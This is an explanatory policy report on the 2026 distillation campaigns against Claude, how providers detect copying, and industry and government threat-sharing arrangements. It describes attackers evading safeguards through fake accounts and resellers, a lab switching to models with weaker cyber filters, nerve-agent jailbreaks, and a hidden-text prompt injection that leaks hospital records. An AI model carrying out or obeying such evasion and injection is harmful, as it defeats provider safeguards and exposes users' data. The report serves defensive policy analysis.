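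In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, of running a campaign to copy Claude's capabilities. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a letter in which Anthropic said the campaign generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba used about 25,000 fake accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). By September Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

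| Lab | February disclosure | September disclosure | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
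| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | | |

All the totals are minimums, and the daily averages are calculated from them. The figures for Alibaba are difficult to reconcile. Those in the June letter work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, at more than 2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily rate of copying, which would mean that Anthropic's countermeasures had done little to slow the campaign, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed, which would mean that its detection had improved. Anthropic does not say which happened.

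The totals also include exchanges that were not training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models'. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The totals therefore measure how heavily the labs used Claude rather than how much their models learned from it.

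The forwarding also created a privacy problem. One person working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry thought they were using DeepSeek, but DeepSeek relayed to Anthropic their requests, which contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

### How a provider recognises copying

A single request reveals almost nothing about whether the sender is trying to copy Claude. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights grounded in real data. Any consultant might write that prompt, but if hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all targeting the same narrow skill, they are probably collecting training data.

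Flagging accounts only because their requests are repetitive would catch many honest customers. A hospital's software might send the same instructions with 50,000 discharge letters, and a researcher might test Claude on thousands of mathematics problems. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every common method of copying also has harmless uses.

Investigators therefore look at the accounts as well as the prompts. The hospital has no reason to hide and would normally use accounts in its own name. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, as if dividing up one job. In a joint September advisory on Chinese copying campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) list further signs, including new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and subscriptions that carry far more traffic than their price would suggest.

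At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts averaged roughly 850 requests each per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A programmer running a coding agent could match that rate on a busy day, but thousands of linked accounts doing so together are much harder to explain innocently.

Accounts may be linked only because their users share a reseller. One resale network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. To identify the labs behind the copying, Anthropic used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the lab's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same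 actors on their own services. Anthropic had high confidence in these attributions, but it has not published the metadata, so outsiders cannot check them.

### What a ban did to Alibaba's campaign

Alibaba reached Claude mainly through two pools of accounts. It disguised the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool with home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

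The ban made Alibaba use up its spare accounts but did not end the campaign. Anthropic gives no daily counts from before and after the ban, so it is unclear how long the copying slowed.

The move may have helped the investigators, because when one kind of prompt disappears from one pool and appears in another, the same customer is probably using both. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so banning those accounts could interrupt more than one lab.

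Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one at a time. If it can find both pools of accounts first, it can close them on the same day, so the lab can't switch from one to the other. But each day of waiting at the peak of Alibaba's campaign would have given the lab nearly 3 million more exchanges with Claude.

Anthropic can also require identity checks for accounts that show signs of resale, and it has strengthened its classifiers for detecting copying. Claude summarises its reasoning, which makes collected answers less useful for training.

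The three US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. A lab would not immediately know it had been caught, as it would after a ban, though the agencies report that Chinese labs check answers for such tampering. False positives would be unusually harmful, because an honest customer who is banned knows something is wrong and can appeal, while one who gets slightly worse answers may never find out.

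### What the rivals share

The agencies write that Chinese labs deliberately spread their copying over several providers so that no single company sees all of it. In a likely example described by Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company with no visible ties to MiniMax to set up a service that resells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Each provider sees only the requests for its own models. If Anthropic gave OpenAI the service's internet addresses and payment details, OpenAI could look for the service's accounts on its own platform without having to rediscover the link to MiniMax.

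Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect copying that broke their terms of service. Urwin (2026) notes in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* that OpenAI and Anthropic have named Chinese labs, while Google has reported a rise in such attacks in late 2025 without naming anyone.

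In February Anthropic wrote that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists threat actors, methods of attack and technical indicators among the subjects on which members can exchange information. Meserole told Congress in June that all six members had joined the Forum's voluntary sharing agreement, and he asked for clearer guidance on what competition law allows them to share. He also called for action against copying, but he did not say that members were using the agreement for that purpose.

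The claim that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum to catch copiers therefore still rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. It is plausible because the channel exists and all three companies have a reason to use it, but none has described what it received from the others or an account it banned as a result. The White House said in April that it planned to share intelligence about copying campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

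### Why Zhipu switched models

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, tried to copy American models' hacking skills before it released its GLM 5.3 model. Its researchers turned public records of software flaws into capture-the-flag exercises and needed a strong model to solve them. They started with Claude Fable, but Anthropic reports that Fable's cyber safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu gave up on it. Zhipu employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US lab's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The other lab's model solved the exercises, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

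This is unusually direct evidence of displacement, because Anthropic learned where the attackers went and why. After most bans, a provider sees only that an attacker has left. The case also suggests that a filter against hacking can protect a model from copying, because a lab cannot train on an answer the filter has blocked.

The evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe that its newest safeguards are stronger than a competitor's. But the account is also awkward for Anthropic, since one of the two models with weaker safeguards was its own. Anthropic has not published what the employees wrote, and the other lab cannot give its side because Anthropic has not named it. The US agencies report that Z.ai had copied billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, but they do not connect this to the episode Anthropic describes.

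Opus 4.6 graded the other model's answers, so Anthropic could see material that Zhipu was taking from a competitor and was well placed to warn the competitor. Anthropic says it shares findings with partners where appropriate, but doesn't say whether it did so here.

Zhipu's switch is an argument for common standards. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and their filters stop 99%, 90% and 60% of attempts to get help with hacking. An attacker who can try all three will settle on the third, where 40% of attempts succeed. Raising the first company's figure to 99.9% would not change this attacker's success rate, but raising the third company's to 90% would cut it to 10%.

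The first company also has little commercial reason to keep improving its filter. Tightening it blocks more honest programmers, who may move to the third company. A shared minimum standard of filtering for all models of a given ability would reduce that loss of customers. The standard would have to cover older models that companies still sell, or attackers could go back to one of those, as Zhipu did.

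The companies could meet the same standard with different filters. That would be safer than all using the same filter, which a single jailbreak might defeat on every model. No standard for providers would stop a lab from using a capable model that it can download and run itself.

### The Chinese response

Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the accusation against Alibaba in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named as one of the copiers three months later. Tian attributed the accusation to American anxiety about losing technological dominance and noted that distillation is common throughout the industry.

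In July Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude Code. According to *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (Hale, 2026), the company had security concerns because the tool had been tracking whether people were using it from China. The ban suggests that some staff had been using Claude Code even though Anthropic does not sell it there. That would break Anthropic's rules, but ordinary programming with Claude Code is not distillation.

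The Chinese government gave a fuller answer on 27 July, after American officials threatened sanctions over the alleged copying. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said the accusations lacked any actual evidence. The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for copying to explain their quality, and that many US companies themselves distil Chinese models.

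The argument about timing is partly convincing for Claude Fable 5. The US agencies write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable to train Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July. Because of the government's suspension, Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks by then. In that time, a lab could collect answers and use them in the last stage of training, but Kimi K3 probably learned most of its abilities from other sources. The argument is weaker for the Opus models, which had been on sale for longer and were Moonshot's main target, according to Anthropic.

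The agencies' advisory supports Anthropic on the main point, since it names five of the seven labs that Anthropic named. But the agencies do not publish their evidence either, and some of it may have come from Anthropic. They also made at least one mistake, listing Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. The mistake does not clear DeepSeek, but it is a good reason to want to see the evidence.

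The ministry did not name the US companies it said were distilling Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and training on such a model's answers is not illicit if the licence permits distillation.

The charge of double standards is harder for Anthropic to dismiss when it comes from people whose work it used. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over its use of their books. Opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud whether or not distillation is acceptable, but Anthropic's record weakens its position on whether a company may train a model on someone else's work without permission.

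### Cooperation when revenue is at stake

Copying threatens the providers' income, which may explain why rivals worked together against it. Fortune (2026) linked the dispute with Alibaba to Anthropic's plans to go public and to the question of whether the company could defend its lead. Anthropic also used the accusations to argue for stricter export controls, which would hold back the same competitors.

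Providers do help each other when they have less money at stake. Anthropic sent indicators from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign to other leading AI companies, and OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the account posing as ordinary Kenyans. Outsiders can't test whether copying gets special treatment, because none of the companies publishes how often and how quickly it warns the others about each kind of misuse.

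Even if the motive is commercial, the cooperation could help against other misuse, because copiers and other offenders use the same resellers. Most of the accounts behind the fake dating profiles belonged to Chinese resale networks. The reseller account that produced the orthopoxvirus grant application shared proxies (servers that hide a user's location) with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. If the companies share what they know about a whole resale network, rather than only the accounts they can trace to a competing lab, they can also find the fraudsters and researchers who use it.

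## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share evidence about dangers specific to the most advanced AI models. The cooperation against copying reported in April 2026 also went through the Forum. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its text, so outsiders know only part of how a warning passes from one member to another.

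### What the members agreed to share

The Forum's job has included setting up secure channels for such information since its launch in July 2023. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also tried simpler exchanges, such as helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports.

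Members share information voluntarily, and it must fit one of three categories. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about nerve agents. Threats are attempts to access a model without permission or to manipulate it. For example, a member might report the internet addresses of a group that uses stolen access keys. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software.

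Each member has published thresholds for what it considers a dangerous ability, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the ones for hacking. A model crosses one of Meta's thresholds if it can break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. It crosses Amazon's if it lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.

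The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, especially weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. Much of the misuse in the earlier cases probably falls outside it, including the fake dating profiles and the posts by fake Kenyan personas. The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow, arguing that companies will keep taking part if the right specialists get a few warnings they can use, and that a broader exchange would send those specialists too many irrelevant ones. Members can still pass on other evidence directly, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the Kenyan account.

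### How a warning would travel

Suppose a tester shows one member a new way to disguise questions about nerve agents, and it works on several companies' models. The table shows where a warning about it would go, as far as the Forum's documents describe the process.

| Stage | What the Forum has published | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to share | Sharing is voluntary, and the item must fit a category | Who in the company decides, how much evidence they need, whether there is a deadline |
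| Sending | The exchange is secure and confidential, and protects intellectual property | What system carries the item, whether the Forum's staff read it, whether the sender can stay anonymous or leave out a member |
| Receiving | Only members have access | How many people at each company see the item |
| Use | Nine permitted purposes, all related to safety or security | Who checks, and what happens to a company that breaks the rules |
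| Result | Sharing has led to improvements | What changed, and whether recipients must tell the sender |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the nine purposes. They would let a recipient add the disguise to its safety tests, search its records for people who had used it, and generate artificial examples to train its model to resist it. Peng and colleagues similarly turned one jailbreak into 1,000 training examples. The recipient could not cite the warning in its advertising to show that the sender's model was unsafe.

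The rules allow companies to train on shared material only to fix safety gaps, but some violations would be hard to spot. A collection of successful jailbreaks may include the model's answers, and a company that receives it could train its own model on those answers to make it better at chemistry or hacking. The company that shared the collection cannot see how a competitor trains its models.

### What the members report after a year

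In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, including guidance on what a model should answer and sets of prompts for testing it. Dual-use prompts cause many of the false positives in the earlier cases, so shared test sets could help companies reduce needless refusals as well as catch attackers.

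The update gives no response times, measured effects or number of items shared, so readers cannot tell whether the six companies exchange something every day or a few times a year. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example. A recipient could measure the effect of a shared jailbreak fairly easily by trying it on its own model on the day the warning arrives and again a month later. The Forum could then publish the average result without revealing the jailbreak or the company.

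The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, gave Congress no figures either. In his written testimony from June, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to favour a few useful warnings over a large volume. The severity scale that Ferreira described in November could help members decide which jailbreaks to share first. Meserole also wanted to know when information that a company voluntarily gives the government might become public, which matters because companies will probably not send warnings they expect to be published.

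In its February update, the Forum announced a pilot with companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of advanced models. In May it was still working on this expansion. In June Meserole mentioned only the six members, and the Forum has not announced that any outside company has joined.

### Why a company might stay silent

A company that sends a warning has to write up the attack, remove customers' data and reveal a weakness in its model to rivals. Those rivals also learn, without doing the work, what may have taken the sender weeks to find out. The May brief acknowledges that companies will hold back information if they expect a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage.

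The following table is illustrative. Companies A and B have each found an attack that would also work against the other. A company gains 5 points when it receives a warning and loses 2 when it sends one.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A loses 2, B gets 5 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 5, B loses 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A is 2 points better off if it stays silent, and the same is true for B. If both stay silent, each gets nothing instead of the 3 points it would get if both shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a similar problem in the wider race to build AI, where each company would be safer if all of them took more care but fears falling behind if it does so alone.

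The result can change if the companies expect to find more attacks. Suppose B shares at first but stops for good once A withholds a warning. A would get 5 points once and nothing afterwards by withholding, or 3 points every round by sharing. If the chance of another round is always above 40%, A expects to do better by sharing.

However, B can retaliate only if it knows that the other company is withholding warnings, and a company that sends none may have found nothing to report. The Forum could reduce this problem by telling members how many warnings each of them has sent. It has not said whether it already does. Withholding warnings is also easier with six members, because a company that sends none can still receive them from the other five unless they agree to cut it off.

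A company may also benefit directly when it protects a rival. If one company's model is involved in a disaster, the public and the government may blame the whole industry. If A gains 3 points from B being protected, A gains 1 point overall by warning B, even if B never warns A. Copying is probably the clearest real example, because a lab that Anthropic has blocked can collect answers from OpenAI's models instead and use them to compete with both companies.

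### What competition law allows

Rival companies that meet privately have to consider US antitrust (competition) law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts usually apply one of two tests. Agreements to fix prices or divide up a market are illegal "per se", meaning that courts do not consider whether they had good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

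Exchanging attack data is usually easy to defend under antitrust law, because a hacker's domain or the text of a jailbreak doesn't help companies agree on a price. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

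Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators of cyber threats or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption may not cover all of the Forum's categories. The addresses of a group that breaks into AI accounts are clearly a cyber threat indicator, but a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent may not qualify because it threatens people rather than a computer system. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between AI companies, but he recommends an explicit exemption because the question is uncertain. Without one, a court would probably still judge the exchange under the rule of reason, where the safety of the companies' products would count in its favour.

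Sharing a warning is riskier when it contains commercial information. Suppose a member reports that a model it plans to release in March can find unknown flaws in banking software. That is a capability of concern, but competitors also learn from the report when the product will come out and how good it is. They could then delay their own releases or raise prices. The member could leave out the date and the model's name and still describe the ability and how it tested for it.

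Agreeing on whom to refuse is even riskier. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that a reseller uses stolen payment cards, Anthropic can search its own records and decide for itself whether to ban the reseller. If all six members agreed to ban any customer that one of them banned, the reseller would lose access to most of the leading American models even though five of the companies had not looked at the evidence. Lawyers call this a group boycott or a concerted refusal to deal, and courts treat some of these as illegal per se. The companies would look especially bad if the reseller had been undercutting their prices.

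Safety might not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about a different kind of agreement, to slow the release of new AI. One expert warned that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from excusing harm to competition because of benefits of another kind. The engineers lost that case after arguing that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

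Automatic joint bans also carry a practical risk. If criminals are using a customer's stolen key, a shared ban list could cut that customer off from six providers at once. None of the nine permitted uses describes such a list, but members may build profiles of threat actors, which is enough for each company to start its own investigation.

Companies have little official guidance on where these limits lie. In December 2024, three months before the members signed their agreement, the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines would have helped the Forum only a little, because they generally protected groups with no more than 20% of a market, and the six members together have far more. ICLE wants the new guidelines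 to protect the exchange of technical threat data regardless of the companies' market share, as long as the companies don't share prices or business plans.

Legal uncertainty seems to affect what companies share. ICLE cites Bloomberg's report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could legally tell each other about copying of their models. Copying is a harder case than an ordinary cyberattack because the suspected attacker is often a competitor, so a court might ask whether the companies wanted to stop fraud or to keep a cheaper rival out of the market. Meserole told Congress that guidance on copying would be especially valuable and asked for similar clarity about export controls.

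The Forum could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a planned arrangement. The Forum has not said whether it has one. Such a letter would not stop customers or competitors from suing, and antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim three times their losses. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

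A new antitrust exemption has become harder to win since AI companies began asking for permission to slow development together. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September on a suit that accuses the four companies of having already coordinated a slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Most of the Chamber's panel also opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. These objections are much weaker against sharing attack data, because a company that receives a warning about a hacker can keep selling as much as before. Legislators would have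 to distinguish an exemption for sharing attack data from one for slowing development, which would be easier if companies requested them separately.

### Who is left out, and what stays secret

GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies, at most six of which could have been members of the Forum, so a warning sent only to members would have missed at least four-fifths of the targets. SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members. Smaller companies probably need warnings more than Google or Microsoft do, since they have fewer investigators. The members' improvements may also push some misuse towards companies that never received the warning.

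The exclusion could also harm competition. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, makes this argument about Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models. It warns of a "transparency vacuum" in which about 40 powerful firms exchange technical data and protect their systems before their rivals can. The Forum's members share warnings rather than access to a model, so the advantage is smaller. But a bank choosing an AI provider might still prefer one that hears about new attacks early, and a start-up with no way to join cannot offer that.

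Admitting everyone would create other problems. Several of the Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of copying develop advanced models themselves. A warning about copying would show them which payment methods and request patterns had exposed them. Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, and a leaked collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Some warnings contain personal information about victims or about suspects who may be innocent. These are good reasons to check who joins and to keep shared information confidential.

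Those reasons are weaker grounds for saying so little about how the exchange works. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how the agreement was implemented and used, and Felstead also noted that few details had been made public. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of warnings sent last year or how long recipients typically took to act on them. With only six members, even totals could hint at who sent what, but the Forum could publish them once a year without breaking them down by company.

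The Forum could also share more widely in stages. Members might receive a jailbreak first, repair their filters, and then pass a description to vetted companies outside the Forum. Those companies would be exposed for longer than members, but they would still be warned. Indicators of attacks on AI companies should go out to everyone much sooner, because they soon become outdated and reveal little that the attacker does not already know. The Forum has not published the conditions for joining its pilot, so companies that want these warnings cannot yet tell how to qualify for them.

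## Government exchanges, an open industry exchange and reporting laws

Since 2025 the US government has been planning an exchange for the AI industry that would be broader than the Frontier Model Forum's. In 2026 it opened a separate exchange for software flaws, and a group of technology companies proposed one that would include the makers of models anyone can download. California, New York and the European Union have written rules requiring developers to report the most serious incidents to officials.

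### The planned AI-ISAC

Firms in one sector, such as banking or water supply, exchange warnings about attacks through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to set up an AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

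An AI-ISAC could relay warnings that have no regular route today. In the invoice case from the first section, banks are best placed to stop the payments, but they do not belong to the Forum. The provider could describe the scheme once to the AI-ISAC, which could pass the description to the ISAC for banks.

Progress on the center has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that a draft memo was still circulating within the government and that he knew of no timeline. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, officials did not want to duplicate what companies already had and were still weighing how much government and industry should each lead. By early December the government had not announced an opening date.

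CISA has also lost influence within the government. In October Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators, but Geller found no sign of CISA in the project (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). A month later Geller reported that the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). Experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

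IT-ISAC, the ISAC for technology companies, thinks the new centre is unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing. Existing ISACs discuss AI threats, share warnings with each other and have secure ways to receive sensitive intelligence, so officials can already pass on any AI threats they know about.

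This objection is convincing for attacks on ordinary businesses. A bank needs to know about the invoice scam whether or not AI wrote the letters. The objection is weaker for attacks on the models themselves, because information about a new jailbreak helps a few dozen developers but is of little use to a water company. An existing ISAC could form a group for those developers, which might be quicker than building a new centre. IT-ISAC has a stake in this, since a new body could compete with it for members.

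AI companies also lack the official status as critical infrastructure that the sectors ISACs usually serve have. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that urged the government to grant AI this status and make CISA the lead agency. This would give the industry access to more federal services.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

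The government moved faster on vulnerabilities that AI finds in software. An executive order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse for AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House (2026) announced the launch of the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July.

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA and the Defense Department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The government has not published a list of the companies involved. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said they included developers of open models but did not name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Another White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including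 Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws.

A company that uses an AI model to find a weakness in common software can report it through Gold Eagle, a platform that the White House developed with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the CERT Coordination Center. Gold Eagle is meant to confirm the flaw, avoid duplicate scans, decide how urgent the repair is and send instructions to those who need them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the platform mainly coordinates this work and does not order companies to fix anything.

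Most of the evidence from misuse investigations does not fit this design. In May 2026, Google caught criminals preparing to exploit an unknown software flaw. Gold Eagle could have handled the flaw, but its published purpose does not include identifying the model that had helped the criminals or passing their prompts and accounts to the company that ran it.

At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but it did not say how many had been received or repaired. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the government also has not explained who sees the findings, how long they stay secret or whether software companies must promise to repair the flaws reported to them. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism,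 major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because AI tools now find flaws much faster than people can repair them.

### An exchange that includes open-weight models

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations brought together by the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft described in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), organisations would report incidents and near misses confidentially, warn anyone affected and work out together what had failed. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. Its governing body would represent the whole industry, so that no single vendor could control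 the findings.

The interest in near misses is a strength. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that a break-in makes the news, but nobody hears about an AI agent that tries to get past a barrier and fails. Brown and colleagues' monitor also used failed jailbreak attempts.

SAFE would apply the same process to open and proprietary systems, but their makers have very different evidence to contribute. Anthropic holds its users' conversations and payment details, and it can change a filter for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model lets other people download the model and run their own copies, so Meta may never have seen a prompt from the surveillance tool that OpenAI found running on Llama. An open-weight developer also cannot ban such a user or fix a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

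An exchange that covers open-weight models needs evidence from the people who run them. For example, a hospital might use an open-weight model to sort its email, and hidden text in one message could make the model send patient records to a stranger. The developer would not see this. If the hospital reports the hidden text and its settings, SAFE can write a test that other hospitals can run on their copies the same day.

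Secrecy is also harder to manage with open models. Closed providers can keep a jailbreak to themselves for a week, repair their filters and then describe it publicly. Some copies of an open model will always be vulnerable, so a published jailbreak may keep working for years. SAFE might have to share the working prompt only with vetted hosts and publish just the settings that block it.

NVIDIA presented SAFE mainly as a way to learn from the failures of AI agents, so it may include little information about users who try to commit fraud or spread propaganda. SAFE was still a draft in August, and its backers were inviting others to help write the rules.

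### What the 2015 Act protects

All of these exchanges depend on companies being able to share evidence without fearing a lawsuit. Besides its antitrust exemption, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for monitoring their own systems for threats or sharing indicators, if they follow the Act's rules. Officials must keep shared indicators out of public-records releases and generally cannot use them to take regulatory action against the sender. The Act also does not require companies to respond to warnings they receive, which should reassure small firms that cannot investigate every warning.

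The Act does not protect a provider from lawsuits over the misuse itself. If a builder claims that a provider carelessly let the invoice gang defraud him, the provider cannot defend itself by showing that it shared the gang's domains.

Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act covers only threats to computer systems and the information on them, and it excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. Much AI misuse is hard to classify under these definitions. The table gives a likely reading of them, but the law is not settled.

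| Evidence | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A domain that controls malware | Yes |
| A jailbreak used to write malware | Perhaps, if the provider's filter counts as a "security control" |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent | Doubtful, since no computer system is at risk |
| Traces of accounts that copy a model | Unclear, though stolen keys make a stronger case than heavy use alone |
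| Prompts for fake political posts | Probably not, unless the user also broke into something |
| Names and messages of fraud victims | Usually not, so the company must remove them |

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the Act's current definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. But he urged Congress to update them and suggested adding distillation attacks, in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Act cannot exempt companies from foreign privacy law, so evidence about European users raises separate questions.

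The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but only through a temporary extension. It originally expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with several lapses. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) gives 11 December as the current end date. On 8 December the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the Act again, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

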